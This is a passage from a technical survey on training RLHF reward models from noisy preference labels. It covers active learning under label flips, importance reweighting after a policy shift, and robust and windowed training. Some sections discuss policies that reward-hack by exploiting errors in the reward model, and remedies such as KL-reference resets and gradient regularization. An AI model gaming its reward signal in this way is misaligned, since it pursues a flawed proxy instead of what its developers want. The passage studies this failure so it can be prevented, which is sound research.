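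The method converges to the rule that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. If labels are flipped at a constant rate below one half, that rule also makes the fewest errors on clean labels. If the flip rate depends on the pair, that rule may not be the best one on clean labels, because a worse rule can agree more often with the recorded labels. Weighting the queries does not change this.

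If the flip rate e is known, the learner can apply the weight to the noise-corrected loss from the previous section. The coin and the flips are separate random events, so the result still averages to the clean loss. But the two multipliers compound, so at a flip rate of 0.2 and a floor of 0.1, a single label can carry a factor of 1/(0.6 × 0.1), or nearly 17.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a version that needs no floor. It keeps a set of rules that are still plausible and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. Over T examples, the expected number of labels it requests is at most of order

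θ × K × (L × T + √T)

up to logarithmic factors. Here L is the average loss of the best rule, θ measures how widely the plausible rules disagree, and K measures how unevenly the loss function responds to a change in the score. Noise keeps L above zero, so the learner goes on requesting labels for a fixed share of the stream forever.

The bound is weak for the cross-entropy loss used in reward modelling. When score differences reach B, K can be as large as 1 + exp(B), which is about 56 for B = 4. For K = 56, with the constant of 4 in the full theorem, the bound exceeds the total number of comparisons unless the best rule's average loss is below about half a percent of the maximum.

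The method did better than this suggests in experiments, all of which used examples from fixed datasets. On handwritten 3s and 5s, it requested fewer than a third of the labels and matched a learner that saw all of them. A simpler version, which set p by the disagreement among ten decision trees, requested between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error was within a percentage point of that with full labelling on four of them and three points lower on the fifth.

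### Asking only where plausible rules disagree

A disagreement-based learner keeps every rule that the labels have not yet eliminated, and it asks for an example's label only if two of the remaining rules disagree on it. In Dasgupta's example, the ten initial labels do not eliminate any threshold between the two large groups. The learner therefore asks about the second group as well and finds out that it is positive, instead of leaving this to chance.

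The original version assumed perfect labels and dropped a rule after a single contradiction, so one misclick could permanently eliminate the right rule. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, trace the noise-tolerant version to the A² algorithm, introduced by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford in 2006. Algorithms of this kind drop a rule only when its error exceeds the best rule's by more than chance would explain.

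How many labels this saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Take all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the data, and find the share of the data on which at least one of them differs from it. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value of

(share of data where such rules disagree) / r

over all r. For thresholds on a line, θ is 2, because a threshold can be off by r in either direction. The coefficient can also be huge. Suppose the right rule is positive only on a short interval that holds 1% of the data. A rule that misses this interval and puts a tiny one somewhere else differs from the right rule on only slightly more than 1% of the data, yet the tiny interval could be anywhere. Almost every example is then worth asking about, and θ is at least 100. Once the learner has found the interval, only its two ends remain uncertain, and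 the ratio drops to 4.

Training a reward model involves a similar search if annotators judge some rare kind of comparison by a different standard. Active learning saves few labels until the learner has found the first few examples of that kind.

### What noise costs an active learner

Without noise, a learner that picks what gets labelled can need far fewer labels. To locate a threshold to within one part in a million, it needs about 20 labels using binary search, compared with about a million labels on randomly chosen points.

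Bounded noise preserves most of this advantage in favorable cases. Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, study linear rules in d dimensions, with examples spread evenly over a sphere and flip rates of at most e. Their algorithm needs about

d / (1 − 2e)² × ln(1/ε)

labels to bring the error within ε of the best rule's, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. The familiar noise factor is back, but halving ε adds a fixed number of labels instead of doubling the total.

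Under arbitrary noise, the logarithm disappears. Let ν be the noise floor, the error of the best rule in the learner's class, and let ε be the excess error that the learner is willing to accept beyond it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that some data distributions force every active learner to request at least on the order of

d × (ν/ε)²

labels, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Ordinary learning from random labels needs about d × ν/ε². The table works these formulas out for a noise floor of 0.2 and, in the bounded case, a maximum flip rate of 0.2. The figures are labels per unit of d, without constant factors.

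| Accepted excess error | Active, bounded noise | Active, arbitrary noise | Random labels, arbitrary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 15 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

The proof of the lower bound uses one common example with an obvious label and d − 1 rarer ones whose labels are nearly coin tosses. For a noise floor of 0.2 and an accepted excess error of 0.02, the labels of the rare examples split 58 to 42. An active learner can skip the obvious example, which accounts for the fivefold saving in the table. But it has no shortcut for finding the more likely label of a rare example, and has to keep requesting labels.

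Those examples with near-random labels closely resemble the late comparisons in the running example, whose labels split 57 to 43. The theorem counts every misjudged example equally, whereas in RLHF a wrong ranking of two nearly equal answers loses little reward. But if the split is close because annotators often misjudge answers that differ greatly in value, the wrong rankings lose substantial reward.

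For two decades it was unclear whether active learning always helps under arbitrary noise, because the known guarantees included the disagreement coefficient, which could cancel the gain. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question with an algorithm whose guarantee doesn't have that coefficient in its main term. For every class of rules, active learning needs only a fraction of the labels that passive learning does, and that fraction is proportional to the noise floor. In the running example, the share of labels against the better output rises from 27% to 43% by the late rounds, so the saving would fall from a factor of nearly 4 to little more than 2, again ignoring constants.

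### When the stream itself moves

Most of these results assume that the examples come from a single distribution. In Hanneke and Yang's formal definition, the unlabelled examples are drawn independently before the learner requests any labels, and the learner only chooses which labels to reveal. In RLHF, the examples neither come from a single distribution nor all exist in advance, because the policy keeps generating new ones as it changes.

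Whether disagreement-based learning still works when the policy changes depends on whether the class contains a rule that is right everywhere. If it does, and the noise is bounded, that rule remains the best one after any policy shift. The learner will also request labels for new kinds of comparison as long as the remaining rules disagree about them. The reasoning behind the method therefore still holds, but the number of labels is no longer predictable, because the disagreement coefficient is defined for one particular distribution.

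It fails when no rule in the class is right everywhere. In the four-group example, the learner might correctly discard the threshold in the middle of the third group, because its error was 5% and the best rule's was 2.5%. If a policy shift then changes the group sizes to 45%, 1%, 9% and 45%, the discarded threshold would have an error of 1%, while the one the learner kept would have an error of 4.5%. All the remaining rules label the third group positive, so the learner requests no labels there and can't detect the change.

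Random queries with a minimum on p would eventually reveal the change. The estimate remains unbiased when the stream changes, but it averages over all comparisons, old and new. In this example, the discarded threshold looks best again only once there are about 71 new comparisons for every 100 old ones. Reweighting the old comparisons towards the current policy could speed this up, but it brings other complications when some labels are wrong.

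A learner could instead aim to be accurate for several policies at once. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, study a learner that must do well on the worst of k distributions. Their bound on the number of labels includes a term of order k × ν/ε², where ν is the noise floor and ε is the accepted excess error. They prove that this term is unavoidable for any learner that has to output a rule from its own class. Because ν is not squared, the term is as large as it would be without active learning. For 20 successive policies, with ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, it comes to 10,000 labels before constants. Even this setting is easier than RLHF, because the learner can sample from all k distributions from the start, whereas in RLHF it cannot sample from policies that have not been trained yet.

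### Choosing which answers to compare

Some theory drops the fixed distribution altogether. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, let an adversary pick the situation in every round. The learner then chooses two of A possible actions and decides whether to pay an expert to compare them. Their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows:

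1. It keeps every preference function that stays close enough to its past predictions on the comparisons it has paid for.
2. It lists the action that each of these functions considers best in the current situation.
3. If they all name the same action, it takes that action and asks nothing. Otherwise it draws two actions from the list and asks the expert which is better.

At first it draws them evenly. Once its estimated losses reach a set level, it shifts towards actions that look good.

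Sekhari and colleagues bound both the learner's regret and the number of questions it asks over T rounds. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen actions fall short of the best ones. Leaving out A and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than the smaller of √T and D/Δ, and the number of questions grows no faster than the smaller of T and D²/Δ². Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. D is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier situations can still be wrong about a new one. They also prove that the dependence on T and Δ is close to the best possible.

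The theorem can be applied to RLHF by treating a prompt together with, say, four answers sampled from the current policy as the situation, and the four answers as the actions. A policy shift then only changes which situations arise, and the theorem allows any sequence of situations. It guarantees good choices among the sampled answers, but not that the policy will produce better ones.

The assumptions are demanding. The class must contain the expert's true preference function, and preferences must be transitive, which rules out cycles like those Xing found in Chatbot Arena. The learner must also know how the strength of a preference determines the probability of a label. This relationship can account for a known, constant flip rate e, but doing so multiplies its slope by 1 − 2e. In the bound, that can multiply the number of questions by up to 1/(1 − 2e)⁶, or about 21 at a flip rate of 0.2,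 though much of this increase probably comes from looseness in the proof. If the margin Δ also falls to a quarter of its value, as the reward gap does in the running example, D²/Δ² grows sixteenfold even if D stays the same. Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical implementation to future work.

Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* uses neither a reward model nor the known curve. In each round, the algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, generates batches of outputs from the current and nudged policies, and asks for N comparisons between the batches. If the nudged policy wins the majority vote, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. The proof requires only that better batches are more likely to win, with a probability that follows a smooth and symmetric rule.

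All of these conditions still hold if labels are flipped at a constant rate e below one half, even if the rate is unknown. The flips multiply the curve's slope at zero by 1 − 2e, so keeping the voting error at its old level takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as for the corrected loss. The algorithm avoids sampling bias by using each label only once, for the policy that produced the outputs, which is expensive when humans supply the labels. The theorem also guarantees only a stationary policy, one that small changes don't improve, and this may be far from the best policy.

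### Does selection collect the bad labels?

Practitioners often worry that active learning is "noise-seeking", because unreliable labels may be what makes an example uncertain. Labels can be unreliable in two ways, which need separate treatment.

If the flip rate is constant, a selection rule that acts before the label arrives cannot collect more flips than random choice would. Suppose annotators flip 20% of labels, and half the comparisons in a pool have a reward gap of 2 while the other half have a gap of 0.5. Choosing the close ones raises the share of labels against the better output from 35% to 43%, but only because annotators are less certain about close comparisons; the flip rate is still 20%. If annotators instead flip 10% of the easy labels and 30% of the close ones, picking the close ones raises the flip rate from 20% to 30%. A noise estimate from a random sample will then be too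 low for the labels the learner selects.

Whether close comparisons are useful despite their noise depends on what the labels are for. At a flip rate of 0.2, finding out which output is better takes about ten times as many labels at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 2. But close comparisons are better for estimating the size of the gap. Without flips, one label at a gap of 0.5 gives as much Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows an estimate, as 2.2 labels at a gap of 2. With flips, it gives as much as about 4. Flips do more damage to easy comparisons because much of the information about the gap's size there comes from the rare labels that favour the worse output, which can't be told apart from flips.

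A learner that only needs to rank responses can use the approach in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022). Its algorithm may decline to classify an example, and provably does so only where the label is close to a fair coin toss. This keeps it from seeking out noisy examples and can exponentially reduce the number of labels it needs. In preference data, the equivalent would be a reward model that may call a comparison a tie.

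In one of Dasgupta's simulations, the learner had to separate two overlapping clusters in ten dimensions, where the best possible error was 5%. It requested fewer than 70 of 500 labels, and after 50 it was as accurate as a learner given labels for randomly chosen points would be after about 500. But it had no advantage until its error fell to about 8%, three percentage points above the best possible. The simulation used the best rule's true error, which a real learner would not know, to decide which rules to keep. Another simulation concentrated the wrong labels near the boundary, and Dasgupta notes that this makes active learning harder because the region the learner queries gets noisier as it shrinks.

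Selecting examples near the decision boundary can do worse than selecting them at random, even when every label is correct and the learner uses the ideal boundary to select them. Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang prove this for logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley-Terry loss, in high dimensions. The effect is stronger when the classes are close together. A poor result from active selection therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were careless.

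The evidence on real human errors comes from images. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) looked for clusters of mistakes in CIFAR100N, a set of photographs in which people mislabelled 40.2%. They predicted whether each label was wrong from the correctness of the labels on the 20 most similar images, and were right about 65% of the time. They compare this with 50% for evenly spread mistakes. But guessing that every label is correct would score 59.8%, and the 65% is accuracy on the training data, so the clustering may be weaker than it appears.

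Clusters of noisy labels would be a problem for a learner that has to cover every region of the data, because it may get stuck choosing examples in the noisy regions. One remedy applies to methods that choose typical examples rather than uncertain ones. After each small batch, a filter flags suspicious labels, and the method treats the areas around them as still uncovered and picks other examples there. On CIFAR100 and a subset of ImageNet with simulated mistakes, this generally beat the same selection method without the filter. On the human mistakes in CIFAR100N, a variant that also avoids suspicious areas was slightly better.

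The filter was less dependable. With 80% of labels replaced at random, it sometimes flagged nearly every label, and the researchers had to put some back at random. On Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with about 38% wrong labels, its estimate of the noise rate was wrong, so they supplied the rate themselves. Even then, the model did better when they trained it on all the selected labels, including those the filter had flagged.

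## Can old comparisons be reweighted for a new policy if some labels are wrong?

After the policy changes, developers have many labels for answers the new policy would rarely write. Importance weighting lets them reuse these labels by weighting each old comparison in the loss by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one was. Wrong labels do not invalidate the method as long as the flip rate depends only on the comparison. But the weights for whole answers from a language model can grow so large that a few labels, right or wrong, determine the fit. The main experiments avoid this by shrinking the weights until they are nearly equal, so it is doubtful that reweighting produced the gains.

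### When a shift does harm

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the best weights depend on whether the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and labels. If it does, equal weights are best. If it doesn't, the best fit changes with the distribution of inputs, and with enough data the best weight for an input is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between this ratio and equal weights.

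*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why a correct model needs no weights. The true label probabilities give the lowest expected log loss on every input, so they also give the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs, old or new.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite samples. They prove that, with a correct model and enough data, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. In one of their examples, a logistic regression with d dimensions and n samples, shifting the inputs by a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the labels raises the error from order d/n to order (d + r²)/n, and weights would only add variance. They argue that large networks are flexible enough to be approximately correct models.

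Reward models may be misspecified. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the true human reward is generally outside the model class, and the cyclic votes Xing found in Chatbot Arena support that assumption. Flipped labels can also cause misspecification, even in a model that would be correct for clean labels.

In the earlier example, three outputs have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the flip rate is 0.2, and no set of scores fits the recorded labels. Suppose 5% of the old comparisons set the best output against the worst, and the rest are evenly divided between the two pairs of neighbors. A reward model trained without noise correction then learns a gap of 0.94 between neighbors. If the new policy produces all three pairs equally often, the weights are 0.7 for neighbors and 6.7 for best against worst, and the learned gap falls to 0.79.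 This is exactly what the model would learn from the new policy's own noisy labels, but it is further from the true gap of 2. The noise-corrected loss with the right flip rate recovers the true gap with or without weights.

### What cancels in the weight

For language models, the weight is easy to write down because the learner can compute the probability of any answer under both policies. Suppose a prompt produced outputs A and B, and the record says that A won. The probability of this whole event is the product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the policy's probability of A, its probability of B, and the probability of that label for that pair. The weight is this product under the new policy divided by the same product under the old one. The prompts come from the same source, and the same annotators would label the pair in the same way, so two of the factors cancel:

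weight = (new(A) × new(B)) / (old(A) × old(B))

where new(A) and old(A) are the probabilities of A under the two policies. Nobody has to estimate how annotators behave or collect any new labels.

The derivation uses the probability of the recorded label, which already includes flips. If annotators flip 10% of labels on short answers and 30% on long ones, that probability still depends only on the pair, so it still cancels, and this kind of noise doesn't change the weights. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the labels the same annotators would have recorded for the new policy's comparisons.

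The reweighted labels still include the annotators' mistakes. If 30% of labels on long answers are flipped and the new policy writes only long answers, the weighted data have a flip rate of 30%, whatever the average was in the old data. Given the correct flip rate for each comparison, the learner can apply the weights to a noise-corrected loss, which then averages to the clean loss under the new policy. Without that correction, more data only brings the reward model closer to the best fit to the noisy labels.

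If the labelling itself changes over time, the label factor no longer cancels out of the weight. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general weight, which is the ratio of the joint probabilities of input and label under the two distributions. Suppose the flip rate rises from 0.2 to 0.404 for a comparison with a reward gap of 2, as in the table of changes that can look alike. Labels favouring the better output would then need an extra factor of 0.79, and labels favouring the worse one an extra factor of 1.57.

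Applying those factors would make the old labels as unreliable as the new ones, so it is better to keep the old labels as they are and correct each batch with its own flip rate. Preference drift is different because the missing factor then reflects what people now want, and training with weights based only on the policies' probabilities would target their past preferences. Fang and colleagues estimate the general weights from a small validation set drawn from the new distribution, using its labels too when the labelling rule has changed.

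### Which shifts can a learner correct with noisy labels?

In *Transfer Learning with Label Noise*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) ask the same question about four kinds of distribution shift. They assume that the probability of a label being flipped depends only on the true label. The table also gives the closest counterpart in preference learning.

| Shift | What changes | Effect of label noise | Counterpart in preference learning |
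|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | None on the weights, but training still has to allow for noise | Policy shift |
| Model shift | The inputs and, independently, the labelling rule | Can seriously distort the estimated change in the rule | Policy shift with preference drift |
| Target shift | How common each label is | Biases the estimated label shares | A policy that gives good answers more often |
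| Generalized target shift | Label shares and the inputs behind each label | Biases the shares and the features meant to carry over | The same, with new kinds of good and bad answers |

Covariate shift is the easy case because the learner corrects it without using labels. In the other three cases, label noise obscures the quantity the learner has to estimate.

Target shift hardly arises for comparisons, because the order of the two outputs is arbitrary and each side wins about half the time. It does arise when people grade single answers. Suppose half of the old answers are good, annotators flip 20% of the grades, and 70% of the new policy's answers are good. A method that matches the new answers to a mixture of the old "good" and "bad" ones would estimate that 83% of the new answers are good, because a fifth of each old group is mislabeled. Yu and colleagues show how to correct this error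 when the flip rates are known.

Wrong labels should therefore affect reweighting for a policy shift less than any other correction. This applies to the average result, and how many labels are needed to get close to that average is a separate question.

### One label can outweigh the rest

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* includes an error bound for a reward model trained with these weights. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ

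excess loss under the new policy ≤ 4 × W × R + W × C × √(2 × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of labels and R measures how flexible the reward model is. For standard model classes R also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a largest weight of W multiplies the number of labels needed by W². Noise correction contributes its usual factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. With W = 10 and e = 0.2, the two together come to about 280 times as many labels.

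The largest weight is often too pessimistic a measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the mean-square weight instead. They study a reward model that nobody reweights, and show that its average error on the new policy's outputs is at most

√(mean-square weight) × root-mean-square error on the old outputs

In the three-output example, the largest weight is 6.7 but the mean-square weight is 2.7, so errors grow by a factor of at most 1.6. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size to 1/2.7, or about 37%, of the number of comparisons. Tang and colleagues measure error against the true reward, so the factor in their bound also multiplies any shrinkage that flipped labels have already caused in the old data.

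The mean square of the weights can be infinite. According to *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), the error bound falls as n^(−1/2) with bounded weights but only as n^(−3/8) with raw, unbounded ones. Halving the bound takes 4 times as much data with bounded weights and more than 6 times as much with unbounded ones. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) describes bounds of this kind as extremely loose in most cases.

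A large weight on one wrong label can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Suppose the model can't distinguish between 100 comparisons, each with a true reward gap of 2. If 88 labels favor the better output and 12 favor the worse one, the fitted gap is 1.99. If one of the 12 then gets a weight of 100 while the other labels keep a weight of 1, the fitted gap becomes −0.23, and the model scores the worse output higher. If the heavy label had been one of the 88, the gap would have been 2.75. Noise correction offers little protection here because it relies on flips cancelling over many labels, and this fit depends mainly on one.

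The weights also depend on the labels, which the error bound does not account for. The proof assumes the new policy was fixed before the old data was collected, but that policy was trained using a reward model fitted to those labels. If a flipped label makes the reward model overrate an answer, the policy produces similar answers more often, and the comparison with that label gains weight. If flipped labels end up with 1.5 times the weight of correct ones, a flip rate of 20% acts like one of 27%, and a correction that assumes 20% will be too weak.

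In a large dataset, a single label has little influence on the policy. Errors that many annotators share are more concerning because they push the policy in the same direction. Developers could avoid the problem by training the policy on one half of the labels and reweighting only the other half, but they would have fewer labels for each purpose. The importance-weighted active learner from the previous section doesn't have this problem because it sets each weight before it receives the label.

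### Weights for whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product over every token in both answers. Suppose each answer is 200 tokens long and the new policy makes each token only 5% likelier. The weight is

1.05^400 ≈ 300,000,000

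If the new policy made each token in a 400-token comparison 5% less likely, the comparison's weight would be about one billionth. In principle the weight is always defined, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability. But a reward model trained with such weights would learn almost entirely from the few comparisons with the largest weights.

When training rewards a high score and penalises moving away from the old policy with strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* mostly used β = 0.05. At that strength, if one answer scores half a point above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. Ordinary differences in score are therefore enough to make the weights extremely large, and the answers that the reward model overrates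 get the largest weights.

The standard remedy is flattening, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full weight, and 0 makes all weights equal. Shimodaira's results favor an intermediate power for moderate samples, because a large reduction in variance can outweigh a little added bias. The language-model experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* used a power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02 and a weight of one billionth into 0.98.

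The main experiments flattened the weights further. They divided the new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability, which limits each weight to 10, and then raised the result to the power of 0.001, which lowers the limit to 1.0023. The researchers describe this power as roughly taking a geometric mean of the ratios for single tokens, but that would require a power of about 0.009 for their chat answers of up to 106 tokens.

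Flattening the weights protects the reward model from the heavily weighted wrong label, which now counts about as much as any other. But it also removes nearly all of the correction for the policy shift, because weights between 0.98 and 1.02 leave the data mix almost unchanged.

### How much of the gain comes from reweighting?

The method still did well in the experiments. The researchers generated about 278,000 pairs of answers from a starting model and labelled them with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy against it. They then computed weights for the resulting policy, retrained the reward model on the same labels, and continued training the policy. Each stage covered 100,000 generated answers. The table gives the share of answers that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

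| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run. The extra time was modest. On Pythia 1B, each retraining took 52 minutes out of a total of nearly 11 hours.

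The method changes more than the reward model, though. Standard RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, using a measure of distance called KL divergence. After each stage, the new method measures that distance from the latest policy instead, which lets the policy travel further. To separate the effects, the researchers trained Pythia 1B on summaries with only some of the changes, one run each:

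| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, the standard training algorithm | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value estimates and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone gained 7.9 points over PPO. At two stages, the full method gained 9.0 points. The extra 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, since the three runs in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The 4.2-point difference at three stages is more promising but still comes from single runs. With four and five stages, the win rate rose to 74.4% and 74.9%.

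The part of the result that the KL reference doesn't explain may also not come from the weights. A reward model retrained on the same labels probably makes somewhat different random errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would lose that advantage. Retraining the reward model at each stage with equal weights could settle this, but the researchers did not run that experiment.

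The two-stage experiments tested different amounts of flattening. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At a power of 0.03, the weight of 300 million becomes 1.8, so the effect of reweighting is no longer negligible. If reweighting caused most of the gain, we would expect stronger weights to help, at least up to a point, but the win rates show no clear trend.

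A later paper with the same first author strengthens the case for the KL reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference repeatedly and never changed the reward model. On the same summarization task with the same gold model, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, a higher win rate than the full reweighting method had reached. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the training algorithm differed and resets needed many more training steps. Resets did not help Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

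Resets seem to work by changing where the policy ends up. In a run on Pythia 1B, the unchanged reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell late in each stage, after the score had levelled off. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that a policy exploiting an error in the reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the policy loses most of the score, and that long training near a fixed reference tends to move it to a flatter region. They also penalised sharpness directly, which gave a win rate of 59.2% on a chat task with Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty and 49.2% for resets.

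As they point out, flatness doesn't help if the reward model has a broad region that is flat and wrong. Wrong labels could create such a region. For example, if annotators consistently favor long answers, the learned reward will rise smoothly with length, without a sharp peak to reveal the error.

The reweighting experiments had no flipped labels or random variation in the labels, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. Another experiment came closer to testing noisy labels by using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, which had a slight bias toward the first answer shown. Win rates were 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of reweighting or vary the amount of noise.

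The best evidence for unflattened weights comes from a toy problem, where each output is a point on a plane and the reward model has four hidden units. Under standard training, the policy stopped improving as the reward model became inaccurate around the new policy's outputs. Retraining with the full weights brought the policy close to the best one in three stages. The reward model was certainly too simple for the task, as Shimodaira's argument requires. The weights also stayed usable with two numbers per output instead of hundreds of tokens.

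### Matching old and new answers without weights

Unlabelled answers from the new policy are easy to generate, and a reward model can learn from them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method that needs labelled comparisons from a source domain but only unlabelled text from a target domain. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A small network called the critic learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. A second output learns rewards from the source labels in the usual way.

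The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury's bound is

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

where K limits how fast the reward can change between similar answers. Unlike an importance weight, this distance stays finite when the two distributions barely overlap, and no single label can dominate the fit.

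The tests of DIAL used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, in most cases close to the accuracy of a model trained on labels in the target language. With only ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from short arguments to full student essays worked less well. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but two simpler methods did at least as well, and training on labelled essays reached 0.86.

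None of these tests involved a policy shift or wrong labels. In the one called "clean-to-noisy", "noisy" refers to misspellings and slang in the text, not to flipped labels. The source error in the bound is the error on clean labels, so a learner with flipped labels still has to correct that term for noise.

Matching embeddings is also risky when the policy has improved. The new answers then differ from the old ones partly in quality, and an embedding that removes every difference between them may remove information about quality too. This should matter less in translation, where a good answer remains good in either language.

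*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) takes another approach, combining a large noisy dataset with a small clean one. Its guarantees hold even when the inputs in the two sets have different distributions, and the method does not estimate importance weights. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, that both sets cover the same range of inputs, and that no part of that range is too rare. The last assumption is harder to meet for long answers, because the answers typical of a new policy may be extremely rare under the old one.

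### Training for the worst case

Developers who don't know how the comparisons will change can use distributionally robust optimization to look for the model whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the idea to a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward between pairs of its own answers. They work out versions for the Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared measures of distance.

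For rewards that are linear in d features, the squared error in the policy's parameters provably falls as fast as d/n in favorable conditions, the same rate as without the protection. Earlier robust versions of DPO guaranteed only √(d/n). In experiments, the method did better than both earlier robust methods and ordinary ones when the mix of human preferences differed from the training mix. Those experiments tested a change in what people want, so they don't show how the method copes with a policy shift.

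Wrong labels are a problem for worst-case training because they tend to have high loss, and worst-case training gives high-loss examples more weight. With KL divergence, the worst distribution multiplies each example's weight by exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ means a larger allowed distance. At a reward gap of 2, a label that agrees with a good reward model has a loss of 0.13 and one that contradicts it has a loss of 2.13, so the contradicting label gets 7.4 times as much weight if τ = 1. With a flip rate of 0.2, contradicting labels are 27% of the data but would have 73% of the weight, so training would pull the model away from the right answer.

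Dr. DPO, which Sahu and Wells cite, adapts the approach to label noise by adding an adjustable parameter for how far to trust the labelled pairs. Such a parameter has to balance opposing aims, because protecting against unfamiliar comparisons requires giving more weight to pairs with high loss, while protecting against flipped labels requires giving them less.

The allowed distance is also a problem. In the 400-token example, if the log of the weight is typical of the new policy's comparisons, their distribution has a KL divergence of about 19.5 from the old one. A set of distributions wide enough to include the new one also includes distributions consisting entirely of one kind of comparison, even a kind that occurs only once in 300 million old comparisons. A reward model protected against all of these could safely learn almost nothing. A narrower set allows useful learning but excludes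 the new policy's distribution, so the guarantee does not cover it.

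## How much drift can a learner tolerate when labels are also noisy?

A learner can also keep up with a changing policy by training only on recent labels. This needs no importance weights, but it leaves fewer labels to average out the wrong ones. Theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s, mostly for changes the learner does not cause.

### How many old labels to keep

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, measure change by the drift rate D, the largest total-variation distance between the distributions of two consecutive examples. An example is an input with its label, and the total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One such event is that a fixed rule gets the label wrong, so the error of any such rule changes by at most D from one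 example to the next. Policy shift, preference drift and a changing flip rate all count towards D.

Suppose D is 0.00001, so the distribution can change by at most 0.1 over 10,000 comparisons. If the learner trains on the latest m labels, the oldest of them come from a distribution up to m × D away from the current one. This staleness grows with m, while the estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of labels, shrinks. With clean labels and a class of rules that contains the right one, the estimation error is about d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The best window makes the two errors equal:

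d/m = m × D, so m = √(d/D) and the error is about √(dD)

Under arbitrary noise, the estimation error shrinks only as √(d/m), and the balance becomes

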